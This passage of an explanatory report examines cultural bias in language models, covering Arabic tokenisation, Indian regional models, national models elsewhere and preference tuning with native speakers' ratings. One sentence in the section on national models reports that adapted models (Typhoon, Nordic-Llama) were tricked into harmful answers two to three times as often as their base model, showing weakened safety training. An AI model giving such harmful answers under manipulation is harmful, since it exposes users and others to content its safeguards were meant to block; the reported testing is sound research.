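2. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text and joins it into a new unit.
3. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers have chosen.

Common words therefore become single tokens, while rare ones stay in several pieces. Naous and Xu found that models did worst on place names that were a single token, especially when the word had another meaning. They argue that the model then starts from the same internal representation whether the word is used as a town's name or an adjective. A larger vocabulary turns more common words into single tokens, including more of these ambiguous names. Models with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies did best on single-token names, and those with very large ones, such as ARBERT with 93,000 Arabic tokens, did much worse.

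The evidence for this last step is weaker than the evidence about ambiguity. A word cut into three pieces usually gets the same three pieces in all its meanings, so the cutting alone does not indicate which meaning applies. Single-token words are also the most common ones, and common words tend to have the most meanings. The models with large vocabularies differ from the others in many other ways, including size. ARBERT has 163 million parameters, while Llama has 70 billion.

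A better test would be to train the same model several times with different vocabularies. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes such an experiment with a small Llama model and vocabularies of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens built from Arabic text. The larger vocabularies split Arabic words into fewer pieces, but accuracy on Arabic tests did not necessarily improve. The benefit of a larger vocabulary therefore seems doubtful, but the experiment does not show that larger vocabularies make names harder to recognise.

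### Is this still a data problem?

These results show that a shortage of local data is not the only cause of bias, even if the part about tokens turns out to be wrong. A shortage can explain the bias for rare names, but not for common ones. Doubling the Arabic text would give the model two million examples of the word for Makloube, and 95% of them would still mean "flipped". That imbalance is a feature of Arabic, not a result of careless text collection. More text could still help a model learn which surrounding words indicate a dish. Larger models also did better on ambiguous place names in every family that Naous and Xu tested, so the strongest current models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

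The vocabulary also comes from data, so one could still blame data for the bias. The method that builds the vocabulary only counts what is in a sample of text, and people choose the sample. The developers of Jais 2, a 2026 model built in Abu Dhabi, set the proportions by hand, with 31% Arabic and 21% each of English and French. Developers who adapt a foreign model often inherit a vocabulary built from other people's text. The first AceGPT, adapted from Llama 2, had only 54 Arabic tokens, little more than the alphabet.

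*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to this reply. It extended the original test to nine Asian languages and compared Llama with Qwen. For most languages, the model with more of the language's script in its vocabulary had the less Western score. The paper treats vocabulary as a clue to how much text in each language the developers used. This does not necessarily contradict the Arabic results, since a vocabulary could be too small for one language and too large for another.

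The reply is right about where vocabularies come from, but it stretches "the bias comes from data" to cover the counting rule, the size of the vocabulary and the ambiguity of Arabic words. The claim then no longer implies that more Arabic text would correct the bias. If Naous and Xu are right about tokens, adding Arabic to the sample could even make the bias worse by turning more ambiguous words into single tokens. Llama 2's 54 tokens are a stronger case for local data, because there the shortage of Arabic was real.

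*Camellia* also shows that the Arabic pattern is not universal. Preference scores were mostly 30–40% in the Asian languages but 40–70% in English, the reverse of the Arabic result. Models were usually better at picking out Asian names from a text than Western ones. In Hindi, Llama found 95.5% of Indian names and 85.4% of Western ones. Hindi, like Arabic, has no capital letters, and some Hindi first names are ordinary words, such as Asha ("hope"). So ambiguity alone does not guarantee a gap in favour of Western names.

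### Newer Arabic models

*Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) reports that GPT-4o showed less bias on CAMeL's 378 neutral sentences when several AI agents with different cultural perspectives debated an answer. The method required no new training data. But Western answers are also acceptable in neutral sentences, so this result does not show how well the method works when only an Arab answer fits.

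Developers of Arabic models have tried both more data and better data. According to *Fanar 2.0* (2026), the latest Fanar model is Gemma 3 27B trained further on about 120 billion tokens of selected text, compared with about a trillion for its predecessor. Its developers also replaced translated examples of reasoning with ones written in Arabic. One of their comparisons includes the previous Fanar model, which had a third as many parameters, but not Gemma 3 27B.

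The Jais 2 team trained its model from scratch on 624 billion tokens of Arabic, including expert-reviewed religious texts. *Jais 2* (2026) reports results on 1,597 multiple-choice questions about Arab cooking, each with five options.

| Model | All questions | Where a dish comes from | Whether it fits religious rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 70B (Arabic-centred) | 79.0% | 85.0% | 50.0% |
| ALLaM 7B (Arabic-centred) | 71.3% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
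| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.7% | 58.3% | 56.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.7% | 55.8% | 82.6% |

Jais 2 did best overall, and its lead was largest on questions about where dishes come from. Its developers had fine-tuned it on their own cooking examples, which may explain some of that lead. But ALLaM, an older and much smaller Arabic model from other developers, also easily beat Llama and Gemma on these questions, which suggests that Arabic training teaches models about Arab food.

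On religious rules, such as what people may eat during a fast, Gemma was 33 points ahead of Jais 2. Judging from the scores, this category had only about 92 questions, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. The Jais 2 team calls religious rules the model's main remaining weakness. Suggesting beer after prayer was also a mistake about religious rules, and a model can make it even if it knows which country each dish comes from. Other developers are working on behaviour more directly, for instance with the Arabic preference data in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026).

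## Language models built for India and other countries

Developers of Arabic models have mostly tested their models' knowledge. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) also tested whether answers from models built for India match Indians' opinions and show an understanding of Indian manners. Several of these models were adapted from foreign ones, so the researchers could compare them with their base models. They concluded that the Indian models fit India no better than global models, and sometimes worse.

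These results are evidence against relying on a regional model for an Indian point of view. They are weaker evidence against using local data to correct cultural bias, because most of these models were trained on very little of it.

### Six Indian models and six global ones

The Indian models, which have 7 to 24 billion parameters, were Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2, Nanda, Aryabhatta, Airavata and Gajendra. The global models were GPT-4o, Mistral 3.1, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Aya. All twelve are now out of date. According to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M (Deprecated)*, the company no longer offers Sarvam-M through its chat service and sends users to a newer model.

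Two of the tests were about values and two about everyday practices.

| Test | What the model has to do | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural map | Answer World Values Survey questions | 10 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Answer opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ | 94 |
| CulturalBench | Pick the right fact about a country's customs | 46 on India, 20 on the US |
| NormAd | Say whether someone's behaviour was acceptable | 29 on India, 49 on the US |

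The researchers asked the questions in English by default. They also tried telling the model to answer as an average person in India, and translating the questions into Hindi. On the last three tests, they shuffled the answer options so that any tendency to choose the first one would not skew the results.

### Why an average American was closer to India

Agarwal and colleagues also used the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which has one axis from traditional to secular values and another from survival to self-expression. They asked each model every question 100 times in ten different wordings, placed the model on the map as if it were a country, and measured its straight-line distance from India.

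With the default instructions, no model built for India matched Indians' answers as closely as Americans' average answers did.

This can happen even if a model gets one of the two scores right. In an invented example, India is at zero on both axes, and the United States is 1 unit more secular and 2 units further towards self-expression. Its distance from India is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2. A model that matches India on the secular axis but is 2.5 units off on self-expression is farther from India than the United States is. Aryabhatta had roughly this problem, since it was close to India on traditional values but close to Western countries on self-expression. Gajendra had the opposite problem, and no model was close to India on both.

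A model can be farther from India than the United States is without reflecting American views, because it could be far from both countries. The exact distances are also doubtful, because Nguyen and Ahmad found that the tone of the instructions alone can move some models a long way across the map.

Telling the models to answer as an average Indian moved the global models about 20% closer to India, but the Indian models only 6%. Asking in Hindi moved the Indian models 18% closer to India, but also closer to the United States. Under some instructions, Sarvam-M was closer to India than the United States is. But its base model, Mistral, was closer still, so Sarvam-M's regional training probably isn't the reason.

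### Measuring a lean towards one country

GlobalOpinionQA takes its questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys and records the percentage of people in each country who gave each answer. The researchers compared these percentages with the probabilities that a model gave to the same answers. They scored similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, so a model scores 1 if its probabilities match a country's percentages exactly and 0 if the two have no answers in common.

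The alignment differential is the model's similarity to India minus its similarity to the United States:

differential = Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)

A negative number means that the model is closer to Americans. But the possible size of the differential depends on how much the two countries disagree. If two towns are 100 km apart, nobody can be 200 km closer to one than to the other. The normalised differential therefore divides by the distance between the countries:

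normalised differential = differential / (1 − Sim(India, US))

It runs from −1 (as American as possible) to +1 (as Indian as possible).

One of the questions asks whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country.

| Answer | Indians | Americans | Sarvam-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 30% | 4% | under 1% |
| Somewhat good | 23% | 13% | under 1% |
| Somewhat bad | 11% | 19% | 1% |
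| Very bad | 17% | 63% | 98% |
| Refused to answer | 19% | under 1% | under 1% |

Based on these rounded figures, Sarvam-M's similarity is about 0.23 to Indians and 0.59 to Americans, and Indians' similarity to Americans is 0.48. The differential is 0.23 − 0.59 = −0.36, and the normalised differential is −0.36 / 0.52, or about −0.69.

Over all 94 questions, Sarvam-M averaged −0.22, which Agarwal and colleagues describe as a 22% lean towards US opinion. Mistral leaned slightly less. Krutrim-2 and Nanda also leaned significantly towards the United States, while the other three Indian models scored close to zero. Changing the instructions or the language shifted scores by only 0.02 to 0.06 on average.

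Sarvam-M almost always answered that military rule is "very bad", which happens to be the answer most Americans chose. But over a third of Americans did not choose it, and the model's answers varied less than those of either population, so calling its answer American is a little misleading.

Aryabhatta, Airavata and Gajendra may appear neutral partly because they were guessing, since they were barely better than chance at judging Indian etiquette. A model that picked among the five answers at random would score about +0.61 on the military question, because Indians' answers were spread fairly evenly, and so would look strongly Indian without having understood the question. Shuffling the options makes this more likely, since a model that always picks the first option will choose each answer equally often on average.

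Guesswork could also explain why, in all four pairs of base and regional models, the regional model's answers were more similar to Indians' answers than the base model's were. Aryabhatta's similarity was 0.59, compared with 0.23 for its base model, Gemma. Similarity to Americans' answers also rose in all four pairs, as one would expect if the models' answers had simply become more evenly spread.

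### What regional training changed

The table shows how often each regional model and its base model correctly answered CulturalBench's questions about India, such as which god Hindus worship in the form of a monkey. The two columns of Hindi results come from the paper's full tables, but the researchers based their conclusions about regional training on the English results.

| Base model | Regional model | Base, in English | Regional, in English | Base, in Hindi | Regional, in Hindi |
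|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 | Sarvam-M | 81% | 79% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemma | Aryabhatta | 50% | 53% | 40% | 49% |
| Llama 2 | Airavata | 57% | 52% | 27% | 39% |
| Llama 2 | Gajendra | 57% | 45% | 27% | 29% |

In English, only Aryabhatta improved, but some of the changes were tiny. With only 46 questions about India, Sarvam-M's loss of 2 percentage points amounts to about one question. Agarwal and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but that seems possible only if the 120 repeats of each question count as separate evidence. The repeats reliably show how a model does on those 46 questions, but not how it would do on others. Gajendra's loss of nearly six questions is more convincing.

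In Hindi, three of the four regional models did better than their base. Three also improved on American questions, though not the same three (Aryabhatta, Airavata and Sarvam-M), so much of the improvement probably came from better Hindi and not from learning about India. A Hindi speaker would still get more right answers from Aryabhatta than from Gemma, although all these models were more accurate in English.

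All twelve models did better on questions about the United States than on questions about India. This alone is weak evidence of bias, because the American questions may have been easier. Comparing the gap within each pair of models is more informative, and the gap narrowed in two pairs. In one, Gemma was 32 points better on American questions and Aryabhatta was 21 points better. But most of that change came from Aryabhatta doing worse on American questions, which doesn't help Indian users.

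The biggest loss was on etiquette. In one NormAd scenario, a guest at a friend's house in India passes the salt with her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Mistral rated this unacceptable, but Sarvam-M's answer identified nothing wrong with it. Over the 29 Indian scenarios, accuracy fell from 61% for Mistral to 35% for Sarvam-M, where guessing would score 33%. Aryabhatta also scored lower than its base, at 38% compared with 48%.

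In an easier version of the test, the question states the rule, for example that people in this culture avoid eating with the left hand. Sarvam-M still scored only 64% on the Indian scenarios, compared with 78% for Mistral. These questions require no knowledge of India, so part of the problem was applying a rule or answering in the required form. Sarvam-M's results therefore don't necessarily show that it lost knowledge of Indian manners.

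The comparison is also an imperfect test of regional data. Agarwal and colleagues used versions of the base models that already had instruction tuning, but developers of Indian models often start from versions without it. A difference between the two models may therefore reflect how well Meta or Google did this tuning compared with a smaller Indian team. This does not matter to someone choosing between the finished models.

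Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M*, the developer's own account, reports more encouraging results. On MILU, the benchmark based on Indian regional and state exams, accuracy in Indian languages rose from 59% for Mistral to 75% for Sarvam-M. But accuracy on MMLU, the American exam, translated into Indian languages, rose almost as much, from 64% to 79%, so most of the gain seems to come from handling the languages better or reasoning better. Sarvam-M may also have learned something about India, since on the English versions it scored 5 points higher than Mistral on MILU but 1 point lower on MMLU. Sarvam-M used its step-by-step reasoning mode in these tests, which may have helped more on some exams than on others.

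### Pizza, Oprah Winfrey and Diwali

Because people rarely use chatbots to answer quizzes about etiquette, Agarwal and colleagues studied everyday writing. They recruited 115 Indians online and asked each to write short texts about a favourite festival, a favourite food and an admired public figure, and an email asking a boss for time off. One group wrote without help, while the others saw AI suggestions for finishing their sentences, which they could accept or ignore.

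| Source of suggestions | Participants | Similarity to unassisted Indian writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 0.559 |
| Sarvam-M | 29 | 0.575 |
| Sarvam-M, told that the user was Indian | 26 | 0.578 |

For the last column, the researchers used an OpenAI model to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared each assisted text with the unassisted ones on the same subject. A score of 1 would mean that the two lists point in exactly the same direction.

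Sarvam-M's advantage over GPT-4o was 0.016, with a plausible range of 0.002 to 0.029. That range is probably too narrow, because the analysis allowed for differences between subjects but apparently not for each person having written four texts. The table also lacks a figure for how similar the unassisted texts were to one another, so it is hard to say how much either model changed people's writing.

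When people began writing about food or a public figure, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. They included pizza, sushi, Oprah Winfrey and Malala Yousafzai, who is Pakistani. Sarvam-M did better on festivals, typically suggesting Diwali where GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But when one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue.

Telling Sarvam-M that it was helping an Indian user made all its first suggestions Indian. Agarwal and colleagues still conclude that this did not help, because the descriptions remained generic or exotic, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story". That seems too harsh, since one sentence of instructions did fix the problem of an Indian writing about dinner and being offered pizza. The model could evidently suggest plenty of Indian dishes but did not do so by default, as with the Arabic models and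 the OpenAI models in the survey experiments. The descriptions are a real fault, but chatbots may write about American food in the same way, which the experiment did not test.

### Was there too little Indian text?

Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of text that Indians wrote themselves. Western internet users wrote most of the pre-training text, and a small amount of translated fine-tuning data cannot offset it. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra all machine-translated English instructions into Indian languages. The researchers found only small sets of native Hindi material, such as one of 6,000 how-to articles.

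Sarvam AI has described its recipe in unusual detail:

1. It collected 11.5 million prompts from public datasets and reduced them to 3.7 million in English.
2. It translated about a third of these into ten Indian languages with models that language experts had helped to train.
3. It had other companies' models write the answers. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote the best ones in formal Indian languages.
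4. It picked out the roughly 5% of examples that called for local relevance and had a model rewrite the answers to suit India.
5. It trained the model further on mathematics, programming and following instructions, where a program can check the answers.

Sarvam AI also had to replace about 0.5% of the answers because of political bias. In one of its examples, a question about American electoral districts gets a reply about the Chinese Communist Party's dedication to a shared future for mankind.

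Sarvam-M was therefore trained on a lot of text in Indian languages, but hardly any of it was local data. Its poor results show that an Indian company working in Indian languages doesn't automatically produce a model with an Indian outlook. But they show little about what would have happened if Indians had written the prompts and answers.

The source of the training answers could explain Sarvam-M's results at least as well as a shortage of Indian text. If models from China and America generate the answers, the opinions and habits in them can pass into the new model however much Indian text there is. Weak base models explain some of the other results. Llama 2 scored close to chance on Indian etiquette, so Airavata and Gajendra started with little knowledge of it to lose or build on. The small number of test questions can explain changes of a few points, but not Sarvam-M's fall from 61% to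 35%.

Without knowing what text Krutrim-2 learned from, we can't count it as evidence for or against the shortage explanation. It might seem to count against it, because the model leaned strongly American even though Agarwal and colleagues say an Indian company seems to have pre-trained it from scratch. But in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026), of India's identity authority, classify it as an Indian-led model with global components.

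Researchers could test which explanation is right by fine-tuning one copy of Mistral on text written by Indians, a second on the same amount of text translated from English, and a third on the same amount written by other models. If the shortage explanation is right, the copy trained on Indians' writing should fit India best.

### National models elsewhere

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models in six languages, using 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions per language from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams.

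| Language | National model | Its score | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2 7B (China) | 85.3% | 45.9% | 81.7% |
| Korean | HyperCLOVA X (South Korea) | 71.7% | 37.9% | 87.6% |
| Thai | Typhoon (Thailand) | 45.8% | 47.1% | 72.7% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama (Sweden) | 61.4% | 62.4% | 95.1% |

Typhoon and Nordic-Llama are adaptations of Llama 3 8B, so comparing their rows with the base model's shows the effect of regional training. Neither improved on Llama 3 8B. The differences amount to about three questions in Thai and one in Norwegian, so they are better read as no change than as a decline.

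Qwen and HyperCLOVA X did much better. Their developers trained them from the start on plenty of Chinese or Korean text, so the results fit the theory that pre-training matters most. In Korean, HyperCLOVA X scored below GPT-4o but about 15 points above large models from France and China. Differences in model size complicate some of these comparisons, but not Qwen2 7B's lead over the slightly larger Llama 3. The source of the Chinese questions is a stronger reason for doubt. They came from C-Eval, a public benchmark that Qwen's developers also use. Qwen2 7B and a version ten times its size got exactly the same score, and both may have been trained on some of the questions.

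Native speakers also rated the models' written answers from 1 to 5. In Thai, Typhoon scored 3.0 for fluency and Llama 3 scored 1.0, but Llama 3 scored higher for fitting Thai culture, at 3.5 to Typhoon's 3.0. As in the Indian result, regional training helped more with language than with culture. However, there were only 15 raters across all six languages, so a half-point difference is weak evidence.

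Adapting a model can also weaken its safety training. When Chae and colleagues tried to trick models into giving harmful answers, they succeeded two to three times as often with Typhoon and Nordic-Llama as with Llama 3.

### Do models reflect their developers' country?

In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) found that American and Chinese models reflect the values of the countries that built them. This seems to contradict the Indian conclusion.

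The researchers used statements from the debating website Kialo instead of survey questions. They asked two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) whether they agreed with 281 statements, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". Each answer counted towards one or more of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, a well-known scheme for comparing national cultures. For instance, agreeing with a ban on unpaid internships counted as rejecting unequal power. The same four models had decided what each statement implied, and human annotators checked a sample.

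On all six dimensions, the American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people do. But the main comparison used only the statements on which the two groups of models disagreed, however few there were. It also counted disagreeing with a statement as the exact opposite of agreeing, so a large gap between the groups was almost guaranteed, and only its direction was informative. If the dimensions were independent, all six directions would match by chance once in 64 times, but they aren't independent, because one statement can count towards several.

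The results for the full set of statements are much less clear. In this table, the American models answered in English and the Chinese models in Chinese, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of unequal power | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
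| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

DeepSeek was closer to Llama than to Qwen on three of these four dimensions. On all six dimensions, the two American models differed from each other by more than the American average differed from the Chinese average. Negru and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek and Qwen capture different but equally valid sides of Chinese culture, or that DeepSeek's developers had international users in mind. With two models per country, it is also possible that nationality explains very little.

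Even if their conclusion is right, it is compatible with the Indian result, because a model can lean towards a country more than other models do and still fit its population poorly. If Chinese people scored 80 on some scale and Americans 40, a Chinese model scoring 50 would lean towards China compared with an American model scoring 45, but it would still be much closer to Americans. That would also be consistent with Qwen's poor match to Chinese respondents on the importance of God.

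A model's country also means something different in the two studies. Alibaba and DeepSeek built their models themselves. Sarvam-M's developers are Indian, but its base model is French and a Chinese model generated many of its training examples. If a model's answers reflect the views of whoever did most of its training, one would not expect Sarvam-M's answers to reflect Indian opinions.

Negru and colleagues think that a model's values come mostly from the later stages of training, where developers choose examples of good answers, while Agarwal and colleagues emphasise pre-training. Neither study tested the same model before and after each stage, so the disagreement remains open. It matters in practice because a few thousand examples of good answers cost far less than trillions of words of new text.

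### Indian models trained from scratch

India now has several language models that aren't built on foreign ones. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) introduces one for Tamil. It also lists Param2, which covers English and 22 Indian languages, and two larger models from Sarvam AI.

According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company trained the 30B model on 16 trillion tokens and the 105B model on 12 trillion, both entirely in India. A substantial part of the multilingual text was in the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. The company also made a lot of synthetic data (text generated by models), so even a model trained from scratch in India may have learned only partly from what Indians wrote.

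In Sarvam AI's own test, Sarvam 30B won 89% of its comparisons with other models in Indian languages. The test used 110 English prompts, mostly about mathematics, science and programming, translated into 22 languages. Google's Gemini 3 judged the answers for fluency, correct script, usefulness and length. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can help people in these languages, but it doesn't measure what the model knows about the places where they are spoken.

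An independent test of knowledge gave a very different result. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) has 3,471 questions on subjects such as Indian law, history, sport and culture, based on schoolbooks and exam guides. An AI model drafted the questions, and three people checked each one. The figures below for Sarvam 30B in Hindi and Tamil are averages calculated from its results by subject.

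| Model | English | Hindi | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 62.2% | 66.9% | 56.9% |
| Sarvam 30B | 48.7% | 38.6% | 33.2% |

Sarvam 30B did worse than Gemma 4 in every Indian language tested and, unlike Gemma 4, was weaker in Hindi than in English. An older Gemma model judged the answers and might have favoured Gemma 4. But Sarvam 30B was also about 10 points behind Gemma 4 in English when a program checked whether the expected words appeared in the answer.

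The two models differ more than their names suggest. Sarvam 30B uses only 2.4 billion of its parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run it but may limit how many facts it can recall. It did outperform the older Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in English. Nobody can say how much its Indian training text helped, because there is no base model to compare it with. The result does show that a model trained from scratch in India doesn't necessarily know more about India than a foreign model does.

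India's IT ministry reported a better result for the older Sarvam-M in *Inspect India Evals* (2026). The model scored 60% on questions about Indian history, law and public services, while four foreign models scored between 10% and 30%. The ministry concludes that models need specifically Indian training. But each model answered only five of these questions, and the ministry's own calculation shows that chance could easily explain the difference between the best and worst scores. The ministry also didn't test Mistral, the model Sarvam-M is built on.

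Evidence about most other national models is missing. Agarwal and Jain looked for public results from the 12 organisations that the Indian government supports to build models. Only Sarvam AI had published results in several of the areas surveyed, and ten organisations had published none. Agarwal and Jain point out that unpublished results are not necessarily bad.

India also has no single culture for these models to match. In *Through the Prism of Culture*, Chhikara, Kumar and Chakraborty (2025) wrote 12 cases about local customs with help from sociologists. In one, a mechanic in a village in Uttar Pradesh wants to marry a woman of his own caste from the same village without upsetting anyone. Many communities in northern India forbid marriage within a village, but all five models tested told him to go ahead. Without special instructions, the best model handled only 41.6% of the cases correctly.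 All five models were American or French, so the experiment does not show whether an Indian model would have given better advice.

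## Native speakers' judgements as training data

Developers can add local data without collecting much text by asking native speakers which of a model's answers are better and training the model to give more answers like those. This should suit a model that has learned something about a culture but does not use that knowledge by default, as was true of many of the Arabic and Indian models.

### How preference tuning works

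In the older method of preference tuning, developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which of a pair of answers people will prefer. It gives every answer a score. If two answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The language model then practises writing answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

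A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does without the reward model. It calculates an answer's score from the language model itself:

score = β × ln(new probability of the answer / original probability)

The developers choose β, which is a small number. Before training, every score is zero, so the predicted chance is 50% for every pair. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely and the other a tenth as likely. The scores become 0.23 and −0.23, and the predicted chance rises to 61%. Training adjusts the model to raise the predicted chance across all the pairs.

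Neither method records why someone chose an answer. If most raters come from one country, the model learns whatever they like, including a tone or an assumption that people elsewhere would dislike.

### A wider gap between kinds of English

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared four small chatbots with earlier stages of the same models. In one test, the models were given transcripts of a word-guessing game played in English by Americans, Indians and Nigerians, and had to guess the secret word. Before fine-tuning, the models rarely guessed correctly, and accuracy differed by only about 1 percentage point between the groups. After fine-tuning, accuracy was higher for all three groups, but the gap was as large as 17.1 points.

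Nearly all of this change came from ordinary fine-tuning, before any preference tuning, so raters were not the main cause. At that stage, one version of Mistral gained 29.3 points on American English, 20.3 on Nigerian English and 15.2 on Indian English. For three of the four chatbots, the preferences came from GPT-4 anyway, not from people.

The chatbots' opinions also moved closer to those of Americans relative to those of people in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not relative to those of people in Brazil, Germany or Australia. The reward model behind one chatbot, Starling, rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States on questions taken from Reddit, but Starling itself did not seem to pick up this bias.

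Fine-tuning improved reading comprehension in most of the nine languages tested, probably because data that developers thought of as English contained other languages. In one dataset, 13% of the 1.3 million examples were not in English. Only 71 were in Bengali, and the model trained on that dataset got worse at answering questions in Bengali.

### Which training stage sets a model's opinions

Agarwal and colleagues emphasised pre-training as the source of the Indian models' outlook, while Negru and colleagues thought the later stages mattered most. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama and Qwen models through these later stages. At intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

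Fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly. A small Llama model trained on people's conversations with GPT-3.5 became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on a set of machine-written tasks became 15 points more supportive. Developers generally use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them opinions.

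Preference tuning on two popular datasets had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. They suspect the tuning did little because the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same position and differed only in style. When they made pairs that took opposite sides, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points. The older method still barely changed that support, probably because it penalises moving away from the original model.

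This implies that native speakers' ratings can change a model's views only if the speakers compare answers that express different views. The experiment does not settle the disagreement about pre-training, which it did not cover.

Cultural material is also scarcer in the later stages of training. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a model to label 5.6 million pieces of data and found cultural content in 65% of a sample of web text. The share was 12% in a fine-tuning dataset, 18% in a preference dataset and 0.8% in a reasoning dataset. Part of the drop comes from the method, because the model labelled whole web pages but only the users' prompts in the later datasets.

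### CARE's questions and raters

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, with about 31,700 rated answers, to test native speakers' ratings directly. Most of the questions are about the culture associated with their language, but 1,245 are about other places, such as Germany or the United States.

The team took many of the questions from existing datasets, after removing general ones such as how many hearts an octopus has. The Arabic part of one dataset yielded only 457 cultural questions out of 14,210. Few questions covered manners or everyday habits, so the team asked native speakers who had lived abroad to write roughly 650 more, using online posts about culture shock as inspiration.

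Local text may lack the answers to these questions, because people rarely write down what everyone around them knows. One is whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film starts or when the trailers start. The team found better web pages for such questions by searching in English than in the local language, though the local language worked better for proverbs and slang.

Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese raters scored nine models' answers from 1 to 10 on how well the answers fitted local expectations. The Chinese and Arab raters were university students, and the Japanese raters were graduates with jobs. As a check, nine more native speakers (four Chinese, one Arab and four Japanese) then each rated answers to 75 questions. Agreement was 0.84 for Chinese, 0.86 for Arabic and 0.92 for Japanese on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected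 by chance.

That agreement is high, but the nine models ranged from the small Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, so many of the bad answers were probably easy to spot. Raters might agree much less when both answers are good.

### Scores before and after tuning

For each training question, Guo and colleagues paired the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one. They tuned four small models on these pairs with DPO, separately for each language, and held out 150 questions per culture for testing. GPT-4o scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 against answers written by people. Its scores correlated with native speakers' ratings at 0.93.

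| Model | Chinese, before | After | Arabic, before | After | Japanese, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 | 6.89 | 5.33 | 5.84 | 5.09 | 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 | 4.88 | 3.30 | 3.86 | 2.63 | 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.28 | 7.61 | 4.61 | 5.06 | 3.78 | 3.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 | 3.61 | 2.11 | 2.38 | 2.34 | 2.35 |

All twelve averages rose, but Mistral's hardly changed in Chinese or Japanese. Guo and colleagues conclude that this kind of tuning helps models that already know something about a culture and does little for weak ones. Llama's results don't fit that conclusion, since it started almost as low as Mistral in Chinese and gained more than any other model.

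The type of question may matter more than the starting score. Llama gained 1.74 points on opinion questions in Chinese, but only 0.72 on questions about specific things in Chinese culture. On questions about specific things, Mistral got worse in Chinese, Qwen in Arabic and Gemma in Japanese. Each category had only 30 test questions, so small changes mean little. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a thousand or so pairs can show a model what a good answer looks like while containing few of the facts it is missing.

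An experiment with the Swallow models supports this. Their developers trained existing models further on a lot of Japanese text and instructions.

| Average score in Japanese | Original model | With CARE | With Swallow's training | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.63 | 3.11 | 5.69 | 6.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.09 | 5.28 | 6.51 | 6.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.34 | 2.35 | 3.41 | 3.81 |

The Japanese training raised scores by 1.1 to 3.1 points, and training on native speakers' ratings then added 0.1 to 0.4. Mistral gained nothing from the ratings alone, but they added 0.4 points after it had learned more Japanese. These gains are strong evidence that local text helps, in contrast to the results for the regional models that did not beat their base models. With both kinds of training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama beat the original 70-billion-parameter version, which scored 5.82.

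### Did native judges make the difference?

Guo and colleagues report that CARE worked better than general preference datasets with 3 to 17 times as many pairs. Those ratios are right for the translated datasets in Arabic and Japanese. In Chinese, the general datasets were at most about a third larger than CARE, and one, HelpSteer3, was smaller. CARE beat every general dataset in ten of the twelve combinations of model and language, though sometimes by less than 0.1 points, a difference that could easily be chance with 150 questions.

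The Chinese results help show why it did better. The last column is the average change for the four models, calculated from the paper's scores.

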